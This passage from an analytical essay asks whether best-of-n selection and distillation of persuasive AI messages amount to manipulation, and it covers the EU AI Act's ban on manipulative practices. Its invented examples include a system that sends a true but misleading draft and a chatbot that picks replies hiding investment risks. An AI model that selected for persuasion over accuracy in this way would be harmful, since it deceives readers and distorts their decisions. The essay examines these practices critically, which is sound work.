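Sessa and colleagues train a model in stages, updating the reference model as they go. Repeating the process can teach the model to write like the best of far more drafts than anyone would generate for one message. If a model already writes like the best of 12, choosing the better of two of its replies is equivalent to choosing the best of 24 from the original model. Ten perfect doublings from a single draft would correspond to the best of 1,024.

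*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also trains a model to imitate best-of-n. It shows that the output of best-of-n belongs to a common mathematical class with the output of methods that change the weights. Under strong assumptions, according to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the probability that best-of-n sends reply y to prompt x is approximately proportional to

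$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where p is the original generator's probability, r is the score, and β shrinks as n grows. Nothing in this expression depends on whether a program rejected any drafts before sending y.

These methods optimize for human preferences in general, and it is uncertain whether distillation would work as well with a score for attitude change. The British researchers' fine-tuning added little persuasiveness, but it used successful conversations as examples, not replies that a reward model had selected.

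Distillation creates a dilemma for accounts that judge a message by its causal history. Suppose the operator trains a model to imitate the bus-lane system, and the model writes B for Beth on its first attempt. If only selection among drafts counts, the operator escapes the charge of manipulation by moving the same criterion into training, although readers receive almost the same mix of messages. If training counts too, the account applies to far more than best-of-n, because most chatbots have learned from ratings of their replies and all of their messages might have a suspicious history.

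The second option is more defensible if the account depends on what the training rewarded. Messages from a model rewarded for changing attitudes, regardless of reasons, have a different history from those of a model rewarded for correct answers. Training on user ratings falls somewhere between, because people may approve of a reply for being accurate or for agreeing with them. This approach avoids condemning every trained model, but it gives up the idea that choosing among finished drafts is a special kind of wrong, since selection is then the clearest case only because it leaves better evidence.

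A model distilled from best-of-n selection still differs from it in two ways. First, the model doesn't predict how a particular reply will affect a particular reader, although it may have learned what works on similar readers. Second, the operator can't change its goal as easily. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n needs only a new reward model when the goal changes, while methods that alter the weights require retraining. It could therefore take an operator only an afternoon to switch a selection system from informing people to persuading them.

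### Measuring selection in bits

A causal-history account could also treat selection as a matter of degree. One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. The number of bits by which selection favoured a message is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{probability with selection}}{\text{probability without selection}}.$$

Selection among n drafts can multiply a message's probability by at most n, so it supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits per message. This limit is 3.6 bits for 12 drafts and 4.3 for 20. The average over the messages that a best-of-12 system sends is lower, at most about 2.3 bits, based on the upper bound from Beirami and colleagues (converted from nats).

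Selection supplies very little information compared with the amount in a whole message. If a reply has 60 tokens and the generator's choice of each involves 2 bits on average (both figures are invented), the reply contains 120 bits, and selection accounts for at most 3% of them. But even a single bit can still matter, because it is enough to decide between an honest draft and a dishonest one. Selection over seven turns can also supply up to 25 bits.

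The same measure works for a distilled model. If training made B 1,000 times as likely, it supplied about 10 bits, and there is no fixed limit on how many bits training can supply. However, investigators would have to separate the effect of rewarding persuasion from everything else that changed during training, for example by training a second model without that reward.

Bits measure how strongly the system selected for a score, not for actual persuasion. With a ρ of 0.3, choosing the best of 12 drafts gains about 0.49σ. Selecting on the drafts' true effects could achieve the same gain with a shift of only about 0.17 bits. Most of the 2.3 bits therefore reflect selection for features that the scorer rewards but that don't move readers. The 2.3 bits will matter more to someone who thinks the sender's aim is important, and the 0.17 bits to someone who thinks a message's function must come from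 its real effects.

Some winning messages are also a problem for this view. If the generator writes 12 poor drafts, a reply of only median quality could win. Selection makes such a reply about 170 times less likely overall, so it receives −7.4 bits, even though the log records that it beat 11 others. We can explain why it won as clearly as we can for any other winner, but the system wouldn't usually send it.

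Treating manipulation as a matter of degree avoids the dilemma because distillation and explicit selection fall on the same scale. But the scale has no obvious threshold, at 3.6 bits or elsewhere. Bits measure how much selection occurred, but judging manipulation also requires knowing what the selection was for, since two bits of selection for frightening the reader are surely worse than four bits for clear explanation.

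### Removing false drafts first

Many operators would want messages that are both accurate and persuasive. The simplest method is to discard any draft with a false claim and then send the most persuasive of the rest. Suppose the bus-lane system does this with four new drafts.

| Draft (invented) | Predicted gain in support | Any false claims? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: cites a study that does not exist | 5.3 | Yes | removed |
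| H: reports that passenger numbers rose 30% in a similar town after it built a bus lane | 4.9 | No | sent |
| J: reports the same rise, and that the town halved fares in the same month | 3.8 | No | discarded |
| K: appeals to fairness between drivers and passengers | 2.2 | No | discarded |

The check stops the system from sending G, which is false, so the reader receives H instead. H is true but misleading, because it leaves out the fare cut that may explain the rise. On Tarsney's account, H is manipulative if the reader would withdraw her support after learning about the fare cut.

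The system is still less indifferent to truth than before. If the 30% in H were replaced with an invented figure, a reliable check would now remove the draft. But adding the missing fact to H would lower its score, and the system would probably rank any version without that fact higher. It responds to whether claims are true, but not to whether the reader has what she needs to judge them. The verdict under a causal-history account should therefore change only in part.

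Whether truth or persuasion explains the outcome still depends on which losing draft H is compared with, but we can measure how much each criterion contributed in bits. Choosing one of four drafts takes two bits. Removing one draft for being untrue accounts for 0.4 of them, and choosing the most persuasive of the remaining three accounts for 1.6. About four-fifths of the selection is therefore for persuasion, although removing the untrue draft was more important.

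Those shares would change if the operator first kept the two drafts that gave test readers the best understanding of the evidence, then sent the more persuasive of the two. Each criterion would supply one bit of selection. If J and K were the drafts kept, the reader would receive J. The operator would be using persuasiveness to choose among informative messages, much as a conscientious speechwriter does.

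Accuracy is a requirement if the system sends nothing when every draft fails the accuracy check, but only a preference if it sends the highest-scoring false draft anyway.

Checks make mistakes too. Suppose half of 12 drafts contain a false claim, and the check misses one false draft in ten. If true and false drafts score equally well, about 8% of the messages sent will be false, compared with 50% without the check. The figure would be higher if the scorer gave higher scores to drafts with the kinds of falsehood that the check misses.

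### Who is responsible

The generator and the scorer together produce a selected message. If the system sends a false claim, the generator's maker can point out that its model also wrote 11 other replies, and the scorer's maker can say that it wrote none of them.

The operator has the weakest excuse because it chose the scorer and the number of drafts, decided whether to check accuracy, and sent the result. The scorer's maker shares responsibility if it sold the scorer without warning that it did not measure accuracy. The generator's maker is more responsible if most drafts were deceptive than if the scorer picked the one deceptive draft in a thousand. When the selection is distilled into a model, more of the responsibility falls on whoever trained it, because a campaign that later uses the model may not know what the training rewarded.

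The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way, between providers, who develop AI systems and supply them or put them into service under their own name, and deployers, who use them. A campaign that builds a selection system for its own use can be both. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) recommend considering who is best placed to take preventive measures.

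Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", if they have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

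The words "objective, or the effect" mean that either a message's purpose or its results can meet this condition. According to the guidelines, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. The objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The prohibition can also apply when a system learns manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for example from its training data or by exploiting human feedback. Distilling a selection system into a model therefore wouldn't exempt it from the prohibition.

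Aiming to persuade people doesn't necessarily mean aiming to distort their behaviour. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent, gives people relevant and accurate information, and lets them evaluate it. It also says that advertising isn't inherently manipulative. But it cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. Draft H might raise that concern, though an omission about bus fares is very unlikely to cause significant harm.

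A selection log would help with some parts of a case more than others.

| What an investigator must establish | What the log could show | What else the investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Whether winning drafts contain pressure or falsehoods more often than losing ones | A judgement that the technique undermines free choice |
| An objective of distorting behaviour | What the scorer ranked, and which honest drafts lost | Why the operator chose that scorer |
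| An effect on behaviour | Predicted effects only | Evidence of what readers did, and whether they could make an informed decision |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Whether the operator ignored warnings about dangerous drafts | Evidence of physical, psychological, financial or similar harm |

The log would be most useful in a case like an investment chatbot that chose replies by the predicted size of a customer's deposit. If the chatbot repeatedly chose drafts that hid the risks over drafts that explained them, investigators could show that the system selected for concealment, and customers' losses could establish the harm. An ordinary political message would rarely meet the requirement of significant harm, however many drafts the operator discarded.

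The prohibition doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory experiment on selection could include techniques that would be illegal in a product. A separate exclusion covers developing and testing a product before its release, but not testing it in real-world conditions, so the prohibition would still apply to a company that tried out its investment chatbot on real customers.
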